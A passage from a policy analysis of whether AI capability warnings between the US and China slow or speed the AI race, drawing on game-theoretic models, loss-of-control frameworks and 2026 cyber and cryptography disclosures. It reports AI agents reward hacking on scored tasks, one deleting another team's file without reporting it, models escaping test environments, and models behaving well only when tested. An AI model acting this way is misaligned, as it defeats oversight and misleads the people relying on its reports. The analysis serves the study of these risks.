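An ordinary capability notice does not show whether the sender has halted training, so the receiver may assume that the sender is already well past the reported threshold. A notice adding that the sender had halted training would be much more useful to a rival that was willing to stop, provided the rival could check this.

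### The gap that the receiver sees

A warning that reveals an advantage therefore does not necessarily speed up a race. Suppose the notice about a model that can break into well-defended networks goes to three governments. The first has a nearly equal model and had thought it was comfortably ahead, so it now has a strong reason to hurry and cut its testing. The second is a year behind and believes a large investment would close the gap, which puts it in the position of Ding's laboratory B. The third is so far behind that it doubts it could catch up, and it might spend its money on patches and allies instead.

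The sender may not know which of these governments it is dealing with. The models of public information assume that both sides learn the size of the gap, but a warning reveals only the sender's position, and often only roughly. If the sender believes it is a year ahead but its rival has secretly caught up, a warning meant to discourage the rival could spur it on instead. Announcing that the lead is too large to close would not solve this, because the rival would have reason to doubt the claim, and proving it might require the sender to show how the model works.

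## Warnings about deception and loss of control

Warnings about AI systems that deceive their developers or escape their control should make a rival more careful, if any warning can. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, proposes a way for governments to watch for this danger.

There are three arguments for caution. One is that the developer suffers first when a system escapes its control, because the system runs on the developer's computers and has access to its work. Another is that an AI system can act over the internet, so the damage may then cross borders, and a government can't protect itself just by letting its rival have the accident. The third is that a state gains nothing by being first to build a system that nobody controls. *Against racing to AGI* makes this point about decisive strategic advantage, a lead large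 enough to dominate every rival. A state has such an advantage only while it controls its leading systems, so if racing makes loss of control more likely, it also makes winning worth less. In Ding's equation, the warning would raise h and might lower v too.

The first two steps conflict, though. A government has a strong selfish reason to be careful about a danger that stays at home, but if the danger spreads, it may ignore the harm to other countries when choosing how fast to go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models this problem for competing laboratories. Each of N laboratories counts only one Nth of the common hazard. In one calibrated case, the risk is 75.0% when they race and 4.1% when they coordinate. Imposing a 25% safety share on every laboratory reduces the racing risk only to 53.6%. If one laboratory adopts the coordinated pace alone, its rivals slow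 down only partway. A warning that frightens each government separately would therefore produce less caution than a joint rule.

A state that receives a warning will show even this partial caution only if it thinks the danger applies to its own models, believes the sender, and can slow down without losing too much.

### Whether the receiver's own models have the problem

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published test results that a rival state could use to argue for either shared danger or strategic advantage. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored or supervised instead of doing the task properly. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and lists the results under loss of control. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8% (Faisal,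 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a file another team was using and did not report it.

These results could alarm an official in Beijing. The four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst performers. If the American companies with the lowest rates still find deceptive models in their own laboratories, Chinese companies presumably have more reason to worry.

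A more sceptical official could reply that only some models have the problem and that someone has nearly solved it. Google's scores alone range from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8%. Newer models also tend to do better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and the later Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. An official who holds this view would treat a warning about deception as a reason to speed up development, because faster progress would fix the problem.

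The results don't settle the argument. The uncertainty is large (for Claude Opus 5.5, the range is 1.2% to 7.8%), and cheating on an office task is very different from escaping human control. The two may be connected, since Faisal also reports Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. A low score is also ambiguous because, as Shevlane and colleagues warned, a model that recognises a test can behave well during it. Still, the alarmed official probably has the better case, because a fix developed in an American laboratory does nothing for Chinese models until Chinese developers have it too.

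Containment failures also make it hard for either government to call loss of control a foreign problem. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports an American security firm's finding that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a British government test environment. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had caused similar breaches.

A sender could make its warning easier to use by saying how far the problem has gone. IST proposes a scale on which level 0 is normal operation. At level 1, researchers have seen signs of trouble only in experiments or controlled tests, and at level 2, isolated cases appear in real use. At level 4, there are widespread incidents and measurable harm, and at level 5, corrective measures no longer work. The hypothetical notice about a model that deceived its testers would be at level 1, or level 2 if several research findings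 pointed the same way.

A receiver could accept the rating and still dispute what it means. According to IST, all seven of its warning signs, including deception and resistance to shutdown, have already appeared in experiments, research or real use. But it also writes that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control "does not yet exist", and an official who wanted to dismiss the warning would quote that statement. Both statements can be true, because the signs might never lead to an actual loss of control.

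### Whether the receiver believes the sender

When a competitor tells a government to slow down because of a danger, the government will wonder what the competitor would gain from the delay. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, examines how this suspicion delays action. The model has two competing AI laboratories, each with a private early warning system. Each laboratory decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

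The model's first result is a trap in which each laboratory sets the level of risk at which it would act too high, for fear of losing its place in the race. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce coordinated safety work. Suppose, for illustration, that both laboratories would ideally act at a 20% risk of disaster, but each has set its threshold at 60% because it expects the other to carry on. A warning that convinces both of them that the risk is 40% changes nothing, even though both accept the evidence. The paper calls this a *hysteresis* trap, a term for systems whose present state depends on their past and which don't simply return to their earlier state when conditions change.

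The second result concerns selective disclosure. A laboratory may be tempted to share only its most frightening evidence to make its warning sound more severe. For example, if it found deception in three of forty tests, it could report only those three. A rival that suspects this will discount the evidence it receives, even when that evidence is accurate. The paper concludes that the rival must be close to verifying the evidence for itself for a warning to be as credible as possible.

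An example with invented numbers shows why this helps so much. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. Its rival would always send a warning if the danger were real, but would also send one 50% of the time if it were not, to slow the government down. After a warning, the government should raise its estimate only to about 33%. It then tests its own models with a method that detects a real danger 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. A positive result raises the estimate from 33% to 80%, and a negative one lowers it to 10%. If the government had believed its rival would send a warning only 10% of the time when there was no danger, the warning alone would have raised its estimate to about 71%.

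Warnings about deception may be easier to check in this way than many other secrets, because the sender can describe a test without handing over the model. But the receiver needs a model capable enough to show the behaviour. A government whose companies are well behind might run the test, find nothing and conclude that the sender was exaggerating. The rivals that could most easily confirm a warning are therefore those nearest the same danger, and they may soon discover it anyway.

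The sender's motive affects whether its warnings reduce risk, as well as whether they are believed. Ding proves that if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of a shared accident, its voluntary warnings reduce the expected accident risk overall, even though some cause a rival to speed up. This result may not hold if the sender also hopes for some other reward, such as tighter export controls on its rival.

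Events in September 2026 came close to that situation. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he warned that AI agents acting together might seize control of the internet within six to twelve months if researchers did not agree to slow down. He wrote that a slowdown would require cooperation with China, but also that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and he asked the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

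When reporters asked about the essay two days later, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run newspaper Global Times had already called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI and a veiled call to contain China. In these remarks, Guo and the newspaper attacked the purpose of the warning without denying that AI could escape human control.

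This exchange is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a warning from Washington. Amodei speaks for a company, his essay was public, and a spokesman's answer at a press conference may have little to do with what officials believe in private. The reply also came only days after American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of maliciously copying the abilities of American models. Even so, it is roughly what the early-warning model predicts when a frightening claim comes with a request that would weaken the receiver. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like for Beijing if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

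China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had given a similar reason for distrust in an article published on 13 September. *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом* (Sizov, 2026) reports his warning that countries with an advantage in AI may cite national security to justify technology controls and monopolise industry standards. An official with this concern would have less to object to in a loss-of-control notice without policy demands.

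### Why a frightened state may still race

A government may believe every word of a warning and decide that it can't afford to be careful. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race in which one of two states will be the first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy takes the whole prize, V, if the system is safe, and pays a cost, I. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer the same harm, D. With p as the chance that it is safe, and nothing for second place, the payoffs are

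going first: p × V − (1 − p) × D − I

going second: −(1 − p) × D

The harm appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state subtracts one from the other to decide whether to go first, leaving p × V − I. In this model, a worse disaster doesn't discourage the race, because waiting doesn't protect anyone from it.

If a state trusts its rival less than itself, fear makes it race harder. Tan calls the additional motive a "saviour premium". The gain from going first becomes

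p_own × V − I + D × (p_own − p_rival)

The last term grows with the size of the disaster. The table is for a state that thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and that loses 10 by going first. It shows the smallest prize that would lead the state to deploy if it had no rival, and the smallest that would lead it to race.

| Harm from a disaster (D) | Prize needed with no rival | Prize needed to race if the rival is equally safe | Prize needed to race if the rival is only 70% safe |
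|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 0 |

When the harm doubles, a state with no rival becomes much more cautious. A state that trusts its rival as much as itself doesn't change its behaviour, and a state that trusts its rival slightly less becomes willing to race for no prize. Between 12.5 and the figure for a state with no rival, two equally safe states race even though each expects to lose by deploying. Tan calls this range the "suicide region" and predicts that even smaller AI disasters would not slow such a race.

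American officials used similar reasoning in September 2026. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". A few days later President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Neither man disputed the danger in these remarks, and someone who took it very seriously could still make Bessent's argument. Amodei reasoned similarly from his fear of a Chinese lead, but he concluded that the world should slow down with America still ahead.

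Tan's result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the receiver doesn't. Tan contrasts it with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who study states deciding whether to race before a race has begun. In that setting, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from losing control outweighs the advantage of being first, much as Roussel and colleagues found.

The harm also cancels only because Tan's game ends with a single deployment that hurts both sides equally. This seems too simple for the systems that a capability warning is likely to describe. Two countries running deceptive models probably create more danger than one, because each model is another chance for something to go wrong. If the developer's own country would suffer first and most, waiting gives it some protection. Tan's proposed remedy relies on the same effect, since a large enough private liability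 on whoever deploys an unsafe system would close the suicide region. The saviour premium is harder to avoid because it arises whenever a state thinks it is more careful than its rival, as most states probably do.

Greater fear might still make a truce possible. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that learn only after a delay that a rival has started racing. At intermediate levels of hazard, mutual restraint then lasts only if firms detect racing quickly enough, but at high levels it can last however long the delay. With any delay, though, a race also remains stable, even when the hazard is very high. A convincing warning could make two governments afraid enough to keep a truce without giving them a way to start one.

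### What the two governments say about losing control

Both governments had talked about loss of control before the quarrel over Amodei's essay. China's 2024 AI safety framework addressed the danger of systems acting autonomously and rivalling human control, and a 2025 expansion added principles to stop AI from "breaking loose", according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). The government has since been turning these principles into rules for AI agents that would leave decisions with the user. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping asked how humans could get along with thinking machines and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, according to Ma's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026). That September, warnings by Anthropic researchers about loss of control drew attention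 in China, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bipartisan US bill of September 2025, included loss of control among the incidents that the Department of Energy might have to evaluate. According to IST's summary, the bill's definition covers systems that act against human instructions, go beyond their intended scope or undermine attempts to shut them down. IST's own definition is much narrower because it requires that the operator be unable to put things right. An agent that cheats on a routine task arguably meets the bill's definition but plainly does not meet IST's. Two governments could therefore agree that loss of control is a grave danger and still disagree about whether a particular notice describes it.

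In April 2026, three American specialists travelled to Shanghai and Beijing to test how much common ground there was (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026, *Ahead of Beijing*). Steven Kelly, a former White House cybersecurity official now at IST, presented its warning scale. Karson Elmgren described technical ways of monitoring AI systems, and Mark Beall, formerly of the Pentagon, drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. They spoke at two public forums and met privately with researchers, officials and people from industry. They concluded that there was a basis for structured talks between the two countries.

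This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The visitors didn't represent their government, they went to argue for engagement, and their account names no Chinese official who agreed to anything. It does mention a Wall Street Journal profile of Bessent that described a standing effort in the administration to monitor AI risks, including "runaway systems". Four months later, Bessent said the United States couldn't pause.

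Chinese policy also combines concern with ambition. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen's September article listed six AI risks and called for faster work on a system to manage them. The first risk on the list was political, that of hostile forces using AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. A security ministry with those priorities may not be the best recipient of a warning about a model that deceived its testers. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, observes that China plans to advance in all areas of AI despite such concerns, and cites the AI Plus initiative to spread AI through the economy, government and research. The initiative doesn't prove that Beijing would ignore a warning, because putting AI into factories isn't the same as racing to build the most capable system. But the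 initiative also includes automated research and development, which is closer to such a race.

### When shared alarms led to agreements

Governments have sometimes responded to a shared danger by making an agreement, which would make it easier for each of them to be cautious. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down but released very little radiation. Other countries studied the American reports and improved their own training and emergency plans. But no treaty followed, because the harm stayed in the United States and seemed to be an American regulatory failure.

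The Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 spread fallout across Europe. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation and Sweden demanded an explanation. Within five months, states had agreed on two conventions, one of them on early notification of nuclear accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency made this speed possible because the Soviet Union was already a member, both blocs trusted the agency's experts, and its staff knew how to draft treaties.

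Agreement on protecting the ozone layer took longer. Scientists proposed in 1974 that common industrial chemicals were destroying it, and the chemical industry resisted regulation for a decade. Researchers found the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. By then the UN had a negotiating framework in place and the manufacturer DuPont had profitable substitutes. The signatories have since phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

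COVID-19 did far more damage than either, yet the agreement that followed was weaker. Scientists shared genetic data and developed vaccines quickly, but governments disputed where the virus came from and rich countries bought up vaccines for their own people. The World Health Organization's pandemic agreement took more than three years to negotiate. It has no enforcement power, and the United States isn't part of it.

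A few famous cases can't establish a rule, but severity alone clearly didn't decide whether governments reached agreement. They agreed more easily when the cause was clear, the harm had visibly crossed borders, an institution was ready and an affordable response existed. Few of these conditions hold for a warning about a deceptive model in a laboratory. Nobody abroad has been harmed yet, experts may dispute the cause, and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency that both the United States and China trust. There is also no substitute for advanced AI, whereas DuPont had one for CFCs.

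The closest match is probably the Three Mile Island accident, which produced no treaty but led American nuclear operators to set up an institute that inspected plants and compared their performance. After Chernobyl, operators around the world copied the arrangement. None of this required a country to give up nuclear power. AI developers could likewise exchange tests for deception and inspect one another's safeguards without agreeing to slow down. A state that had taken part would be much better able to check for itself the next warning it received.

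## Warnings about cyber attack and code-breaking abilities

Any state could benefit from breaking into networks or reading encrypted messages, so news of these abilities should invite more competition than news of deception or loss of control. Two disclosures in 2026 offer a partial test. In April, Anthropic announced what Claude Mythos Preview could do to software, and in December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography.

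The companies published both warnings openly, and neither was a formal notice from one state to another. No public record shows what the Chinese government decided as a result. The evidence of a Chinese response is mostly what Chinese companies launched and what a few prominent people said, and some of them had a commercial interest.

### What Anthropic revealed and withheld

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

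Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published measurements the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. In one experiment, models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks.

Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before other developers had a similar model. Anthropic also withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws, because nobody had fixed them yet. For some of these it published a *hash*, a short code computed from a document. The hash does not reveal the document's contents,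 but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can check that it existed in April and hasn't changed since. A government could use the same method to warn a rival now and prove later that it wasn't bluffing.

Some of what Anthropic did reveal would help a rival decide whether to compete. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A rival could therefore expect the same skill from any sufficiently good coding model, without a separate cyber programme. The method was also simple and fairly cheap. The researchers gave the model a program and a short request to find a flaw, and a thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000.

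Anthropic also had to explain why defenders should hurry. Its reason, that other developers would soon have the same ability, might encourage a rival. Published estimates also suggested that Anthropic's lead might not last. Anthropic's chief executive thought that Chinese or open-source developers could match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. In June David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

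In its April announcement, Anthropic also wrote that the new cyber capabilities were another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". A Chinese official reading it would have found both a warning about software and a statement that China should stay behind.

### Chinese responses from April to September

The technology company Tencent responded within two days. Tencent's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026) begins with Mythos, then describes an automated platform that the company's Zhuque Lab was using to find zero-day flaws, which are flaws a program's own developers don't know about. Tencent can't have built the platform in two days, so Mythos was probably just a good occasion to publish.

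The claims of Qihoo 360, one of China's largest cybersecurity companies, are harder to interpret. In April Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese cybersecurity at ETH Zurich, analysed a series of announcements 360 made in the weeks around the Mythos disclosure. According to SecurityWeek, the company said it had found close to 1,000 flaws with the help of an AI system, more than 50 of them highly severe. It also credited the system with about half the flaws it found while winning the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest.

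Benincasa thought the system fell short of Mythos and compared it to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the search instead of doing the whole job alone. Microsoft also credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with one of the flaws that 360 claimed. But Benincasa told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Insurance Journal, that the announcements pointed to real progress in the underlying technology even if 360 had exaggerated.

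The Tianfu Cup took place in January (Simonovich, 2026, *Cato CTRL Threat Brief*). By its own account, then, 360 was using the system more than two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the announcement can't have caused the project.

On 24 June, the Chinese company 360 launched two tools that it called a domestic answer to Mythos and a capability China could not do without, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). One tool, Tulongfeng, searches for flaws, and the other, Yitianzhen, automates defence. Quartz reports that the company's founder, Zhou Hongyi, said in his speech that such a powerful weapon "cannot be held only by others". He worried about "one-way transparency", in which Americans could search Chinese systems for flaws but China could not respond in kind.

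The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* reports that Zhou compared Mythos to nuclear weapons and said there had never been a real nuclear war because both sides had them. He estimated that Chinese models were 20 to 30% behind the best Western ones, and said that China couldn't wait for them to catch up before looking for flaws. 360 would make up the difference by combining weaker models with its own security expertise and automated tools. Zhou reasoned like a receiver for which h is negative, because he thought China would be safer with the ability than without it.

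Also in June, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. According to Axios, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at working as an agent. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, separately estimated that a Chinese model of the Mythos class would arrive before the first quarter of 2027. Only the timing connects GLM-5.2 to the Mythos announcement. GLM-5.2 is a general-purpose model, and Z.ai would presumably have released it anyway.

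*China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that Chinese officials privately feared the United States could turn Mythos into an offensive weapon. In an article of 13 September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. According to Martin, Chen wrote that some countries could now find many flaws quickly, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China, and did not discuss China's own offensive operations.

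### Pursuit, defence and marketing

OODA Loop presents these events as part of a historical pattern in which one nation demonstrates a capability and its competitors "inevitably seek to follow suit". The order of events fits that claim, but it would also fit if Chinese companies were already working on the technology and then compared their work to Mythos.

Judging whether a warning led to pursuit of a capability requires some idea of what would have happened without the warning. The best evidence of pursuit would be a training run brought forward, a larger budget or a team moved to a new project, along with documents showing when and why the plan changed. A launch after the warning is weak evidence, since the company might have launched then anyway.

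A state that only wants to defend itself can do so by repairing flaws in its own country's systems. An observer can therefore check whether a state that receives a warning looks for these flaws and reports them to people who can fix them. By this standard, Zhou's call for deterrence was not defensive, because repairs would not enable China to threaten retaliation.

Marketing is the most likely explanation when a claim helps a company sell something and outsiders can't check it. Zhou also had an unusually direct commercial reason to talk about Mythos. 王's *当漏洞正被AI重新定价 360想打造中国版Mythos* reports that he told the same conference that newcomers to the industry, by which he meant Mythos, would probably put China's security companies out of business before they did so to one another.

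| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence about 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | Plans that changed after 7 April because of Mythos | Its claimed total rose from about 1,000 flaws in April to 3,432 in June, but no earlier plan is public |
| Defence | A search of Chinese systems, followed by repairs | It started a scheme with 20 Chinese suppliers to look for flaws in their products |
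| Marketing | Claims that help sales and that outsiders cannot check | It launched at an industry conference, and Reuters could not verify its figures |

The total may have risen because 360 sped up, or only because a working system kept running. Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of the 3,432 flaws, or about 3%. The June launch therefore looks mostly like marketing, probably with some real defensive work behind it. But Zhou also sits on China's top political advisory body, so he may have been pitching to officials as well as customers. If the government responded by funding a national programme, the marketing would have led the state to pursue these capabilities.

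It is also unclear how much of the reaction was to the capability itself. Zhou complained that Chinese companies were shut out of Project Glasswing. After the American government restricted Anthropic's models in June, he called this proof that Washington wanted a monopoly. If Chinese companies had been able to get their software checked, part of his argument would have been much weaker, though he could still have argued for a deterrent.

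Chinese law makes defence and offence hard to separate. According to Simonovich, companies must report every flaw they discover to the industry ministry within 48 hours and may not share it with foreigners. Benincasa argues that this gives state intelligence agencies access to the work of the country's best researchers. A flaw that 360 finds in Windows while protecting Chinese offices could therefore also help Chinese hackers. American agencies also decide whether to have a flaw repaired or keep it secret, under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but China's law makes private companies hand over what they find.

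A count of Chinese products would also miss people who get some of the benefit of these abilities by using American models directly. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to run an "autonomous vulnerability research program" and had found several zero-day flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

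The clearest competitor to Mythos may have come from another American company. In June OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and less likely to refuse requests, and Axios reports that it beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key tests. Even in this case, no public evidence shows that Mythos prompted the change.

### Signs of caution

There was also evidence of restraint in the same months. Washington's first step was a voluntary 30-day review, which officials weakened before signing, according to Creative Collaboration's *AI finds 10,000 vulnerabilities. China is copying the models* (2026). The Trump administration then ordered Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline for everyone, including Anthropic's employees, out of concern about a possible *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. By 6 October Anthropic was offering its strongest models to vetted security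 professionals under three levels of access.

These measures mostly controlled who could use the models, and they would look much the same if the government wanted to keep a weapon for itself. Zhou read them that way. A rival would more easily believe that the United States was being cautious if American agencies also limited their own use.

The two governments were also talking, and in September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Relations had been poor over the summer. DigiChina's *Forum* describes "tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models" before the World AI Conference in July. Stan's report of Chinese anxiety about Mythos came only weeks before Xi was due to meet Trump, so the fear may have made talks more attractive to Beijing. But the timing is weak evidence of this, as it was for 360's launch.

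At the July conference, Xi said that AI must always be under human control, according to Renmin University of China (2026). He also urged countries not to stretch the idea of national security too far in AI. A day after Chen's article, China's internet regulator published a new version of its AI governance framework, which lists loss of control as a core risk. The framework is guidance, not law. Xi's remarks and the framework suggest that Chinese leaders take the dangers of AI seriously, but they reveal little about whether China would give up an ability to attack networks.

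A decision by the Chinese developer Moonshot is more direct evidence. On 23 October it released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

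Moonshot gave up a result it could have advertised, which a company trying only to match Mythos would have had no reason to do. A reputation for safety may also help sales, though. Without the change, the new model would have beaten its predecessor by 57.5 points, and Moonshot gave up only 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. The remaining improvement fits what Carlini and colleagues found with Mythos, which became good at hacking because it had become good at programming. Companies may not be able to make a model much better at programming without also making it much better at hacking.

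Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, so other people can try to train the missing material back in. There is also no evidence that Moonshot left the material out because of Anthropic's warning. Still, the decision to omit it shows that a Chinese company in a close race will sometimes accept a lower score on a useful ability.

### The cryptography disclosure

The US government learned of the second disclosure first, followed by Britain. On 2 December, the public received two somewhat different messages. The three agencies made their reassuring announcement, and the NSA alone issued a notice that called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can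 be true if the attacks are still difficult to carry out but defenders need years to prepare.

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the agencies had been referring to their discoveries. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect the post-quantum standards, newer encryption methods from NIST, the US standards agency, that should also withstand quantum computers. The companies are moving their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

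They withheld the names of the algorithms and their methods, but rivals now know that the weaknesses are mathematical and that the new standards don't share them, which narrows the search. After receiving a briefing, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, went further and advised people to assume that every system using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two families that protect most internet connections, might be affected.

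Prince's advice reached Chinese readers on 6 December through 智东西's *OpenAI与Anthropic发现密码体系缺陷 呼吁后量子密码迁移* (2026). The article reported the American notices fairly neutrally, then described recent results from the Chinese company MiniMax as a domestic breakthrough in the same field. It appeared a day after the joint statement, too early to show whether anyone in China had changed their plans.

MiniMax dates its results to 20 November. It announced them in China on the evening of 22 November, according to 第一财经's *MiniMax披露内部模型密码分析成果* (2026). Four days later, *国产模型扎进 AI4S 深水区，几毫秒破译尘封18年密码学悬案* (高, 2026) discussed them alongside Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. MiniMax therefore published before either American announcement, and it was not responding to the American discoveries unless it had heard about them while the US government was keeping them secret.

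MiniMax had tested an unreleased model on a set of problems published by researchers from ETH Zurich, Anthropic and elsewhere. The set included 135 encryption schemes that experts had reviewed without finding a practical attack. For one of these, a hash function called Waterfall-256, the model found pairs of different messages with the same hash in 0.045 seconds, which defeats the purpose of such a scheme. It also worked out a usable secret key for ROLLO-I-128, a proposed post-quantum scheme, from the public key in about six seconds.

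These results are impressive, but both schemes were unsuccessful candidates in past contests to choose American standards. Breaking them is far less useful to a spy than breaking something banks use today. This may also explain why MiniMax could name its targets while the American companies would not.

MiniMax's work makes the December announcement look less dangerous as an idea hazard, because at least one Chinese company already knew that AI could break encryption schemes that had survived expert review. Before the American announcement, however, it could not have been sure that a similar search would succeed against cryptography in current use. A laboratory deciding whether to devote months of computing time to the problem now has a better reason to try.

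The results also support an argument that the American companies made after pausing some of the work at the government's request. In their statement, they pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A pause might still protect what the companies have found, but it can't do much to stop a rival from making its own discoveries.

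### Why defenders everywhere need to know

Someone who finds an ordinary software flaw can tell the program's maintainers privately, wait for a fix and publish the details afterwards. Anthropic did this with the flaws it described in OpenBSD and in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. Everyone who installed the fixes benefited, including users in China.

No single maintainer can repair a weakness in the mathematics of encryption. Every bank, hospital and ministry has to replace the affected cryptography in its own systems, and it can't start until somebody tells it to. Two of the best-equipped technology companies in the world are hurrying and still expect to need until 2027. Delay is dangerous because an adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them once it learns how to decrypt them.

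Defenders don't need quite the same information as attackers. They mainly need to know which standards are safe and how quickly to adopt them. In the December announcement, the companies gave this information but withheld most of what an attacker would need to know about which algorithm is weak and how to break it. Naming the safe standards still hinted at where the weaknesses were, and defenders can't easily decide which systems to replace first without knowing which algorithms are weak.

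Software repairs create a similar problem. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos could build working attacks from flaws that were public but not yet widely repaired. Each published repair therefore also helps attackers target anyone who is slow to install it. However, according to Martin, reports of new flaws had reached record levels by mid-September, but attacks had not risen in proportion. Defenders may have used their head start well, though some attacks may not have been discovered.

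The two disclosures differed most in how much they helped a rival defend itself. Chinese users could install fixes to shared software such as Linux, but Chinese companies had no access to Mythos to check their own products. 360's scheme with 20 suppliers was partly a response to this. After the December disclosure, China could protect itself without matching the American ability to break the old cryptography, because it could adopt the published post-quantum standards without anyone's permission or develop its own replacements.

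China might still want that ability to read other countries' messages. But the ability becomes less valuable as those countries replace their encryption, until it is useful mainly for reading messages recorded before the change and those of anyone who ignored the warning. In Ding's terms, a warning that gets defenders to act can lower v, even though a rival also learns from it that the ability exists.

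## Abilities that are both a danger and an advantage

A government that hears about a rival's cyber tools can repair its own networks, and one that hears about a rival's deceptive model can test its own models for deception. Neither response helps much against automated AI research. A state might want this ability more than any hacking tool, and might also have more to fear from building it.

### Faster research and weaker oversight

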